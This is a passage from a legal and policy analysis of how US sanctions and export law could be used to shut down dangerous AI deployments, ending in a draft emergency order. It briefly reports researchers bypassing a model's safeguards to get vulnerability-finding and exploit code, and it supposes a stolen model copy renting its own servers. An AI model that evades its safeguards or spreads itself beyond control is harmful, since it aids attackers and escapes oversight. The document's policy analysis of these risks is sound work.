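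Microsoft paid OFAC just under $3 million, less than 1 percent of the $404.6 million maximum penalty and about a quarter of the value of the sales. OFAC reduced the penalty because it did not consider the case egregious and because Microsoft had reported itself, investigated thoroughly and cut off the blocked customers. A very large company could regard such a sum as a cost of doing business. But a cloud company that knowingly kept a dangerous model online would lose most of those reductions and could face prosecution.

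### Finding out who rents the machines

Hackers could rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators found out who they were. President Trump responded in January 2021 with Executive Order 13984, on identity checks for foreign cloud customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined those checks with the reports on model training that President Biden's 2023 AI order called for. The proposed rule covered companies that rent out basic computing resources, which it called "infrastructure as a service". It had four main parts:

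- *Identity checks.* A provider would have to verify its foreign customers, including the people who really own or control a corporate customer, and make its foreign resellers do the same.
- *Training reports.* It would have to tell the Commerce Department when it knew that a deal could let a foreigner train a large model with possible uses in hacking.
- *Special measures.* The commerce secretary could forbid or restrict accounts for a particular foreigner, or for customers from a country with many foreigners who misuse American servers.
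- *Exemptions.* A provider with a good programme against abuse could ask to be excused from the identity checks.

The rule would have made the order much easier for the cloud provider to carry out, since the provider would already have had the name of the Singapore subsidiary's owner. Officials could have learned of a model's dangers from the training reports before anyone used it.

Critics objected to the rule's scope and doubted its benefits. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition could cover almost any online service that lets users enter information. That seems exaggerated for an ordinary chatbot, because the proposal was about services on which customers can run software they choose. An AI agent that writes and runs programs for a customer is harder to classify.

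ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little about the threat almost ten years after declaring the hacking emergency. Other commenters had warned that skilled hackers would evade the checks and that honest foreign customers would move to foreign providers. The checks would probably work better against a laboratory that needs thousands of chips for months than against a hacker who needs one server for a night, because a provider has more reason and more time to investigate the laboratory.

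The rule does not appear to be in force. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by a company that sells identity checks, says the rule was not final as of May 2026. The post predicts that the training reports will survive, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that called for them. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the identity checks still have a legal basis. Without a rule, practice varies. Commenters told the department that providers had no standard questions for new customers and normally asked for an email address and a way to pay.

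### Banning a service to a whole country

In June 2024 OFAC banned some cloud services to Russia without naming any customers. Its *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* forbids Americans, wherever they are, from supplying anyone in Russia with cloud services for software used to manage a business or to design and manufacture goods. It also bans related technical support, and computer consultancy in general. OFAC (2024) explained that cloud services include software used over the internet, which is also how people use a hosted AI model.

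The ban has several features that an AI order could copy. Companies had three months to prepare, until 12 September 2024. The ban excludes services to American-owned businesses in Russia, and services for software that the Commerce Department allows to be exported there. On the day OFAC announced the ban, it also reissued a general licence for telecommunications and certain internet communications. An order could similarly forbid Americans to supply an AI hacking tool to a particular country without restricting ordinary chatbots.

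American companies had less to lose from this ban than they would from a similar ban covering a growing market. Microsoft, for example, had already suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022.

A ban based on location also needs a reliable way to tell where customers are. TradeStation, an American online broker, agreed in OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) to pay $1,110,661 for serving people in Iran, Syria and Crimea. According to OFAC, new software for its mobile app had accidentally disabled one of its two layers of location blocking. OFAC (2025) also reported that some support staff at Exodus, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, had advised users in Iran to hide their location with a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Exodus paid $3.1 million, although DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026) describes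 its wallet as "non-custodial", meaning that the company never held its customers' money. An AI developer could not assume that it was safe from penalties just because it supplied software and left users to operate it.

### Sanctions on hosting companies

OFAC has also used the 2015 hacking order against companies that rent servers to criminals. It designated two Russian hosting companies in 2025, Zservers in February and Aeza in July. That November it designated Hypercore, a British company that OFAC said Aeza had used to move its operations and avoid the sanctions. A hosting company can rename itself and transfer its internet addresses in days, so OFAC has to keep looking for the replacement.

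American companies did not all respond quickly either. In May 2025 OFAC designated Funnull and its Chinese administrator. Funnull, a company in the Philippines, bought internet addresses from large cloud providers and resold them to operators of investment scams. Five weeks later the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the administrator still had accounts at several American technology companies, including Facebook, GitHub and PayPal. Personal accounts matter less than servers, but companies that overlook the accounts of a man on OFAC's list could easily overlook a laboratory using a new name.

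### Cutting off too many people

The law gives a company good reason to close a doubtful account, because it may pay a penalty if it keeps a customer who turns out to be blocked. If it closes the account and the customer turns out to be lawful, it loses a subscription and can argue that it acted in good faith.

In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people who had connected from Iran and other places under sanctions. Some of them lived in Canada or Europe and had only visited the sanctioned places. Slack apologised and restored accounts it had closed by mistake. Banks have been similarly cautious. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network found that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banking, most often delayed transfers, extra fees or unusual requests for documents. The study could not separate the effect of sanctions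 from that of money-laundering rules, but banks apply both through the same checks.

Tornado Cash is the closest example to an open-weight model. After OFAC designated it in August 2022, the software site GitHub took down its published code and suspended some of its developers' accounts. OFAC explained the next month that Americans could still copy, discuss and publish the code, and GitHub restored a read-only copy. Researchers had lost a public source of the code for several weeks, even though nobody had banned it.

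AI companies could overreact on a larger scale. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down a model for all users because it could not sort them by nationality to follow an export order. An IEEPA order against one Chinese laboratory might lead an American hosting site to remove every model built on that laboratory's weights, including versions that American hospitals had tested and adapted. OFAC could reduce the damage by listing the exact models and accounts the order covers and by answering common questions on the first day.

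### Where there is no intermediary

Third parties cannot carry out an order against a user who no longer needs their services, such as someone who runs downloaded weights on her own computer.

A foreign data centre is beyond OFAC's direct control, but it may need American chips. In January 2009 the Commerce Department decided that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The department's November 2026 rule on chips for overseas data centres narrows that gap. It covers computing capacity above roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, counted across linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that centres already providing more than that to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule gives foreign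 operators a reason to find out who their customers are, but it would do little about a data centre in China that uses Huawei chips.

Resellers make an order slower to carry out and less certain to work. A blocked laboratory could rent American machines from a company in Malaysia that rents them from another in Singapore, and the American provider might see only the Singapore company's name. The provider could threaten to cut off the Singapore company unless it identified its customers, but the answer might be false, and closing the account would also disconnect every honest customer on it.

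When a developer runs a model in its own data centres, as Meta does with much of its AI, there is no cloud provider or other outside host to order to shut it down. The government would have to order the developer itself to switch off the model, or order the power company and internet carriers to stop supplying the data centre. Cutting the power could also shut down unrelated services and the systems that protect the model's weights. If the developer is American, the Act would also require that a foreign country or national have an interest in the property or transaction the government wanted to stop.

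### Who answers for a cut-off

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* criticises governing through "chokepoints", the points that money, goods or information must pass through. It is about a June 2026 order under which AI developers voluntarily give officials early access to their strongest models. The article argues that this style of government relies on presidential discretion, avoids ordinary rulemaking and, where possible, the courts, and lets officials reward friendly companies and punish others. Large companies may like the arrangement because they, unlike their smaller competitors, help to write the rules.

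The June order cites no statute and compels nobody. An IEEPA order would be more accountable in one respect, because it would rest on a statute whose limits a court can enforce. But it would also carry penalties, and the people it affected might have nobody to hold responsible. If a cloud company closed a small firm's account because the firm's name resembled a blocked laboratory's, the company would cite section 1702(a)(3) and the government would say it had never ordered the closure. TikTok's users could challenge the ban in 2020 because it was public and aimed at a service they could name, but the owner of a wrongly closed account may not learn which list led to the closure.

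The usual defence of relying on these intermediaries is that nothing else is as quick. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* warns that major AI legislation could be months or years away and that the government must use its existing powers until then. Even the supply-chain rules can take 86 days to produce a ban, whereas a bank or cloud company can act on a newly listed name the same day. This speed is a strong reason to use intermediaries in the first days of an attack. But the same memo says that presidents should rarely create a comprehensive licensing programme without Congress. Once officials have had a few months to write a rule and hear from the people it affects, speed no longer justifies skipping those steps. IEEPA still lets the president keep the original order in force by renewing the emergency once a year.

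## How does IEEPA compare with the export order used on Anthropic in June 2026?

The export order was easier to issue than an IEEPA order would have been, because it took only a private letter from the commerce secretary. IEEPA would probably have given the government a stronger legal argument, since it covers services more clearly than export control law does. The June order appears to be the only federal order that has taken an American developer's deployed models offline.

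### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not permanent residents of the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes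 to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Two weeks later Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. There were more than 100 partners, according to the Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable stayed offline until Anthropic restored it on 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the whole order. In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on releasing future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

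### How dangerous was Fable?

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made "a cyber weapon" operable. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

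Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code.

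Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

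The public evidence favors Anthropic's argument about this one technique. Its comparison with other models is specific, and the government does not appear to have published a rebuttal. But officials had good reason to worry about a broader bypass. Anthropic itself says that Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that only the safeguards kept Fable's users from the same abilities.

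Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had regularly sent such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. Kessler said the letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

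Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- *Military intelligence.* Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- *Emerging technology.* Section 4817(b)(1) of the export control statute lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

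The military intelligence rule is poorly suited to a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign spies might well want the models, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner in every country unprecedented. The emerging technology provision is less tied to particular countries, but it has its own interagency and public notice process. Six days after the order, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

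Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a White House official pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licensing. Under the resulting clause, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the clause covers only Section 3 of the order. It therefore did not stop Lutnick from requiring a licence under a different law.

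Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the June order. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary reviews would have to take that warning seriously.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce treated a foreigner's use of Fable as an export, although the model never left Anthropic's servers. The statute defines an export as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it (U.S. Code's *Chapter 58*). Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have meant to control:

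- *The weights.* These are the clearest case, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers who could repair the safeguards.
- *The model's answers.* The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that helped a user build one might therefore count. Lutnick's letter named the models, however, and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make.
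- *Access to the running model.* This is the only theory that supports cutting off every foreign user, and it has the least support in earlier practice.

Commerce had taken the opposite view of remote access. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau did not treat the use of software over the internet as an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

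The government's best argument rests on distillation, the copying of a model through its replies. If enough questions can extract a model's abilities, giving someone access starts to look like transferring the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order argues in response that the bureau does not count potential access as a release. The export rules also let companies give foreigners in the United States a program's machine-readable version, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

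That reply slightly understates the danger, given the scale of the copying that American agencies have alleged. But the copier gets a new model that behaves like the original, not the original weights or code. Commerce would need to persuade a judge that training a rival model on the original's answers "releases" the technology behind them, and the wording of the rules makes that difficult.

### What an IEEPA order would have required

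IEEPA avoids most of this argument because the president does not need to show an export. A foreign customer's interest in its subscription is enough, and OFAC's ban on some cloud services to Russia is a precedent. The two laws also differ in procedure:

| | Export control law | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start | The commerce secretary | The president, or an official acting under an existing order |
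| Declared emergency | Not needed | Needed, and renewed every year |
| Publicity | A private letter is enough | The president must publish the declaration and report to Congress |
| Maximum civil penalty | About $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction | $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction |
| Ordinary administrative review in court | Mostly excluded by the statute | Available against an agency's decision |

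The difference in speed may be small. The fear about Fable was that foreigners would use it for hacking, and the 2015 hacking emergency is still in force, so a president could have signed an order under it that same Friday evening. If no existing emergency had applied, White House lawyers would have had to write a new declaration and explain why the threat was foreign, which could take days.

Secrecy could matter more. A private letter lets officials warn a developer about a flaw without telling hackers that it exists. The June letter served that purpose badly because nobody can quietly withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic announced the order that night, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later, but the government's evidence stayed private. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials were increasingly making major policy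 through private letters to individual companies. An IEEPA order would at least have put the president's finding about the threat on the public record.

The maximum criminal penalties are the same under both laws. The Commerce Department can also take away a company's right to export. If access to a model counts as an export, an AI developer that lost this right could lose all of its foreign customers.

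### Is IEEPA "shakier"?

The Harvard essay accepts that IEEPA covers more kinds of dealing than export control law, but calls it an "even shakier" basis for the June order, for reasons that are weaker than they look.

Export control law limits the control of informational materials just as IEEPA does, although the essay argues that only IEEPA exempts them. Under section 4813(b) of the U.S. Code, Commerce generally may not use the export statute to control an item that section 1702(b) of IEEPA protects. If Fable's replies are exempt information, the government generally can't control them under either law, and both laws have the same unsettled exception for controlled exports.

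The essay is right that the 2019 supply-chain order would have been a bad basis for restricting Fable, because that order deals with technology from foreign adversaries. But this objection applies only to that order, and the president could have used the hacking emergency or declared a new emergency.

The essay also points out that OFAC has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter, so Commerce has an advantage when officials have only hours to act and no IEEPA order is ready. OFAC's closest tool for a single company, an asset freeze during an investigation, is far more drastic. But a president could fill the gap with an order that lets the Treasury or Commerce send binding instructions to named developers, since section 1702 includes the power to "direct and compel".

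IEEPA would still have been a doubtful basis for cutting off every foreigner. An IEEPA order has to deal with a foreign threat, and the British government's AI Security Institute, which lost access while it was testing the models, was unlikely to pose one. An order limited to China, Russia and accounts that officials suspected of hacking would have been much easier to defend. It might also have left Anthropic time to keep the models running for everyone else.

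### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech makes software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable. The company is based in San Jose but has software developers in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On 23 June, it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and to restore its access during the case. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that loses ground to competitors during a shutdown may never recover it.

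Legion alleged that the order exceeded the export control statute, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Lutnick had not used IEEPA, but it makes sense that Legion relied on it, because section 4813(b) applies IEEPA's information exemption to export cases. The Administrative Procedure Act claim was harder because Congress exempted most export control decisions from that act. Legion could still argue that Commerce had no power to issue the order at all.

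No court appears to have ruled on these arguments. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which gave Legion the access it wanted and the government grounds to call the case moot. Legion could reply that the case was not moot because Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Without a ruling, Commerce can use the same theory against another developer, which would also have to decide within hours whether to obey.

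### How a ban on foreigners stopped Americans too

Americans lost access to Fable and Mythos, which Lutnick had not forbidden them to use, because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones in 90 minutes. An IEEPA order against foreign subscriptions could likewise cut Americans off from a popular chatbot, even though the statute gives the president no power over purely domestic use.

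The two laws would affect American businesses differently. Lutnick's letter covered each foreign person who used the models, so a hospital in Ohio would have had to keep a nurse on a temporary visa from using Fable. This is presumably why he later had to exempt his trusted partners' foreign employees. An IEEPA order would more naturally regulate the hospital's contract, in which the nurse has no obvious interest, so a developer that knew its business customers could probably keep serving American ones.

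A president facing a wholly domestic failure might be tempted to use this side effect. If a model sold around the world shut down part of an American hospital network, he could ban foreign access and expect the developer to switch the model off for everyone. But the order would have to deal with a real foreign threat, and a judge would be suspicious if officials had talked only about American hospitals. The hospitals would also stay connected to the model if the developer could tell its American customers from its foreign ones, and the June order gave developers a strong reason to learn how to do that.

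## What would an order to stop a dangerous AI deployment have to say?

The order would have to describe a foreign threat, name the dealings it forbids, and permit the work of people defending against that threat. If foreign hackers were exploiting an American model, the order most likely to survive in court would close the hackers' accounts and let the developer keep operating. The order could shut down copies of the model on American-owned machines, but copies on foreign-owned machines would probably keep running.

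Suppose an American company hosts a model called Heron. Hackers abroad have opened accounts with the company and are using Heron to break into American water and power companies. They have also stolen Heron's weights. They run some copies on machines in Virginia and Singapore that they rent from an American cloud company, and others in a data centre that a foreign company owns.

Drafters could take most of their wording from two earlier orders. Executive Order 13694, *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015), dealt with hacking. Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, dealt with foreign cloud customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has proposed rules under it but not finalized them.

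### The threat finding

> Persons outside the United States are using the AI model Heron, and stolen copies of it, to break into the computers of American water and power companies. I find that these intrusions endanger the national security and economy of the United States, that the threat is unusual and extraordinary, and that its source lies in substantial part abroad.

This wording identifies the intrusions as the threat, rather than Heron. If the president found that Heron was dangerous, the developer would answer that Heron comes from California, not from abroad. The information exemption is also less likely to cover an order based on intrusions than one based on what Heron tells its users.

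President Obama's finding in 2015 was a single sentence about hacking "originating from, or directed by persons located" abroad. Both halves of that phrase would be useful in an order about AI. "Directed by" covers a hacker overseas who rents a server in Virginia, and "originating from" covers a copy of an AI on a foreign server even if nobody is directing it.

A court would probably reject a challenger's argument that the threat's real source is a weakness in an American product, because foreign exploitation of an American model meets the foreign-source requirement. The president should still publish facts with the finding, such as the dates of the attacks, the share that came from abroad and what the developer had already tried, in case a judge takes the chief justice's word "primarily" literally.

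### A new emergency or an old one

> I expand the national emergency declared in Executive Order 13694 to cover these intrusions, whether or not a person directs each one.

The president does not need to declare a new emergency. A 2026 White House notice continued the hacking emergency for another year from 1 April, and in the 2021 cloud order the president relied on that same emergency simply by finding that "additional steps must be taken".

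Relying on the old emergency without changing it carries a small risk. The 2021 order defines malicious activities as those that "seek to compromise or impair" computers and networks. That clearly covers hackers, but if a stolen copy of Heron spread to new machines without instructions, a challenger could argue that nobody was seeking to do either. President Biden's 2024 data order expanded an existing emergency to cover a related threat, and one similar sentence would solve this problem.

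### Three ways to write the ban

| Design | What it would stop | Likeliest legal challenge | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the developer | Heron's hosted service and most of the company's other business | No foreign interest in the whole company; no warrant | The stolen copies |
| Ban foreign transactions in Heron | All foreign customers' use of the hosted model | The ban is broader than the threat; the information exemption | The stolen copies; hackers using American accounts |
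| Close listed foreign accounts | The known attackers' use of Heron, and copies on American-owned machines | Weak evidence about a particular account | New accounts; copies on foreign-owned machines |

*Blocking the developer* would need new text. The 2015 order let the Treasury block "any person" who had given technological support to serious foreign hacking, and did not explicitly require the person to know about the hacking. As written, it could have covered an American developer whose customers turned out to be hackers. In June 2025, President Trump changed "any person" to "any foreign person" in the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* says this already appeared to be the policy, because the Service could not find a case of the government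 using the hacking sanctions against an American.

A president could write new criteria that covered Americans, but the developer would cite the 2025 change as evidence that even the White House thought the sanctions were meant for foreigners. The developer's ordinary foreign shareholders and customers would probably not justify freezing all its property, and in California the Treasury would normally need a warrant for the freeze. Freezing the property would do nothing about the stolen copies, and it would make it harder for the developer to help investigators find them.

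*A ban on foreign transactions in Heron* fits the statute much better, because every foreign subscription involves a foreign interest. It would also cut off a bank in London and a university in Seoul that had no part in any attack. If the developer could not separate foreign customers from American ones, it might have to switch Heron off for everyone, as Anthropic did with its models in June 2026.

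The narrowest order would *close listed accounts*. The 2021 cloud order already describes something similar. It lets the commerce secretary forbid or restrict an account if there are reasonable grounds to think a foreign customer has a "pattern of conduct" of obtaining American computing services for hacking. The secretary must first consult six other officials and consider whether milder steps would be enough and how much the action would harm legitimate business.

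Nobody could use that power in an emergency, however. The order forbids the secretary to impose such measures until 180 days after the rules on identity checks become final, and they are still only a proposal. A new order could keep the test and drop the wait:

> (a) No United States person may provide computing services, or access to Heron, to a foreign customer listed in the annex.
>
> (b) A company that holds a listed customer's files must preserve them and the usage logs, and may not return them to the customer.
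>
> (c) The Secretary of the Treasury may list another foreign customer on reasonable grounds to believe that it is using Heron, or a copy of Heron, in these intrusions.

This version is easier to defend because each listed customer clearly has an interest in its own account, and closing that account directly addresses the attack. Ordinary users keep their access to Heron, so the information exemption hardly matters. The tariff ruling doesn't block the order either, because the order prohibits dealings and raises no money. The most likely plaintiff is a listed customer who says that hackers hijacked its account. If that is true, the government can reopen the account and keep the rest of the order in place.

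Hackers can evade the narrow ban by opening new accounts under other names. Paragraph (c) lets the Treasury follow them to those accounts, but always some hours late. The Treasury also could not order the foreign data centre to switch off its machines. It could threaten to block the data centre's owner, because the 2015 order still covers foreign companies that give hackers technological support. That threat might work on a company that needs dollar payments and American chips, but it is unlikely to work on one that a hostile government protects.

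The president could start with the account list and move to a wider ban if the attacks continued. A record showing that the narrow ban had failed would be good evidence that the wider one was necessary.

### Definitions

The model is hard to define. Investigators could identify the stolen weights by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files, but if a hacker changes a single number in the weights, the fingerprint changes too. A definition that covered everything "derived from" Heron would be too broad, because it could include thousands of harmless models that other companies had trained partly on Heron's answers. A workable definition might cover the stolen files and any version made by altering them. Companies would be most exposed to penalties over borderline cases, so the Treasury should list the versions it knows about.

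The usual definition of a "United States person", which both earlier orders use, is helpful because it includes anyone in the United States, whatever their nationality. A hospital's nurses on temporary visas could therefore keep using its account, which they could not do under Lutnick's June 2026 letter.

The same definition covers an American company's foreign branches but not a separate subsidiary organised under Singapore's law, and a cloud company may well run its data centre there through one. The order should therefore also cover foreign companies that Americans own or control, as the sanctions on Iran do. The subsidiary might object that Singapore's courts could hold it to its contracts, so it would be safer to direct its American parent company to have the accounts closed.

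A new order should define "computing services" to include access to a hosted model. The 2021 order covers only services on which customers can run software they choose, so it covers a rented server but probably not an ordinary Heron subscription. Drafters could copy, almost unchanged, another of the 2021 order's definitions, which excludes hacking that American law authorises. A security firm hired by a water company to test its defences could then keep working.

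### Licences

> The Treasury shall issue licences with this order for (i) investigating, containing or repairing the effects of the intrusions; (ii) securing or examining copies of Heron; and (iii) up to 30 days of service to hospitals, utilities and emergency services that depend on a listed account.

Private investigators would need the licence in item (i). The 2021 order exempts authorised intelligence, military and law enforcement work, but private security firms would handle much of the response to an attack on a water company. Without a licence, a firm's employee who opened the hackers' files to see which pumps they had reached might be dealing in property the order controls.

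Item (iii) is for honest customers who use the same reseller account as hackers. Thirty days would give a hospital in Kuala Lumpur, for example, time to switch providers, but the licence should require the reseller to cut off the hackers immediately.

The developer's engineers could keep working without a licence, because this order does not freeze the developer's assets. If the president did freeze them, the security staff would need their own licence.

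Under a wider ban on foreign access, licences could depend on safety tests. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the government might require American laboratories to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. Heron's developer could then win back its foreign customers by showing that new safeguards stopped the attacks. After the tariff ruling, any fee for such a licence should cover only the cost of processing it.

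The 2015 order applies "notwithstanding any contract" signed earlier, and an AI order would need the same words. A customer who had paid for a year of computing might sue for compensation, but courts have rejected most such claims.

### Evasion

The 2015 order bans any transaction that "evades or avoids" its prohibitions, attempts to violate them or causes a violation. It also bans conspiracies to violate them. Drafters of an AI order could copy this language almost word for word. It would cover a hacker who rented new machines through a friend's company, and the friend too if he knowingly helped.

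The clause works less well against software that acts by itself. A "person" under the 2015 order is an individual or an organisation, so a stolen copy of Heron that rented its own server could not break the law. Renting the server would still require somebody's money or identity, and investigators could pursue anyone who knowingly supplied either.

The cloud company that rented out the server is a more likely target for penalties, even if it did not know who the customer was. To keep cloud companies from closing every account from the countries involved, the order could exempt a provider from penalties if it closes the account within 24 hours of learning the customer's identity. That rule would also give companies the fair notice that ExxonMobil lacked.

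### Who runs the order

President Obama put the Treasury in charge of the hacking sanctions, in consultation with the attorney general and the secretary of state. President Trump put the Commerce Department in charge of the cloud rules. The Treasury seems the better choice for Heron, because companies already check its lists and it has staff who issue licences. The Treasury would need technical advice from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on which accounts were attacking.

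The order must work without further regulations. OFAC issued its *Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* in December 2015, about nine months after the hacking order, and planned to expand them later. The 2021 cloud order depends on regulations that are still unfinished. A drafter in an emergency should therefore prohibit the conduct directly, with words such as "no United States person may", instead of telling the secretary to propose regulations.

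The order needs to let the Treasury add accounts, because the president cannot sign a new order each time the hackers change names. The Treasury's listings are easier to challenge in court than those in the president's own annex, so the Treasury should write down its evidence for each account it adds.

### No warning beforehand

> A listed customer could copy its files or move to another provider within minutes. I find that notice before a listing would make these measures ineffective.

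President Obama made a similar finding in 2015, citing how quickly people can transfer "funds or other assets". Judges generally accept that no warning was given but expect reasons soon afterwards, so the Treasury should send each listed customer an unclassified explanation within a few days.

The waiver should not apply to the developer or the cloud companies. They are helping to carry out the order, and a few hours' notice would let them point out, for example, that a listed account belongs to a hospital. If a listed customer turned out to be an American front company, the government should get a warrant before taking control of its files.

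### An end date and a way to appeal

> These prohibitions end after 90 days unless I publish a new finding that the intrusions continue. A listed customer may ask the Treasury to reconsider, and the Treasury shall answer within five days.

IEEPA doesn't require an end date for a particular measure, and the 2015 order has none. A short time limit would still help in court, as it did for President Nixon's import surcharge. It would also make officials check whether the closed accounts were still dangerous. Hackers might wait for the ban to expire, but the president could renew it if there was evidence that they were still active. Separate sanctions on identified hackers would not need to expire.

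The five-day limit would be hard to enforce against the government if drafters copied the standard last paragraph of both earlier orders, which says that the order creates no enforceable "right or benefit". The Treasury should therefore repeat the deadline in a short regulation, because courts can make an agency follow its own regulations.

After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that Congress should require disclosure and judicial review for any restriction on an AI model, and perhaps provide for a congressional override. A president could include disclosure and a quick internal review in the order itself, but a congressional override would need a law.

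### The report to Congress

President Obama's letter on the hacking order, in the White House's *Blocking Property and Suspending Entry of Certain Persons* (2015), has the same date as the order. It mostly repeats what the order does and doesn't name a country. Presidents also report when they add to an existing emergency, as President Biden did in a short message that accompanied his January 2025 changes to the hacking sanctions, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025).

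For Heron, the government should write a fuller letter that explains which countries the attacks came from, why it believes so, and why it chose to close accounts instead of restricting the model. It can present evidence that would help the hackers in a classified briefing. Leaving out these details is unlikely to get the order struck down by itself, but a careless statement could. For example, if the letter complained about Heron's political answers, a challenger would use that to argue that the order was really about information.

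### The first 72 hours

The following timetable assumes that investigators already know which accounts the hackers use. Finding that out could take much longer than writing the order.

- *Hours 0 to 6.* Officials give the developer and the cloud company the account details and ask them to suspend service and save the logs. Their terms of service probably allow this, so most of the accounts could close before the president signs anything. White House lawyers adapt an order that they prepared in advance.
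- *Hours 6 to 24.* The Treasury, Justice, State and Homeland Security departments agree on the list and check it with the companies. Justice Department lawyers review the order, and the White House calls congressional leaders. The president signs. The Treasury issues the licences at the same moment, and the report goes to Congress.
- *Hours 24 to 48.* The cloud company confirms that the copies in Virginia and Singapore have stopped. The Treasury blocks any hackers it can identify under the 2015 order. Diplomats ask the government that hosts the foreign data centre to act, and the Treasury warns the data centre's owner.
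- *Hours 48 to 72.* The Treasury publishes the account list and answers common questions. It handles the first appeals and adds new accounts. Government lawyers may already be in court opposing a request for a restraining order.

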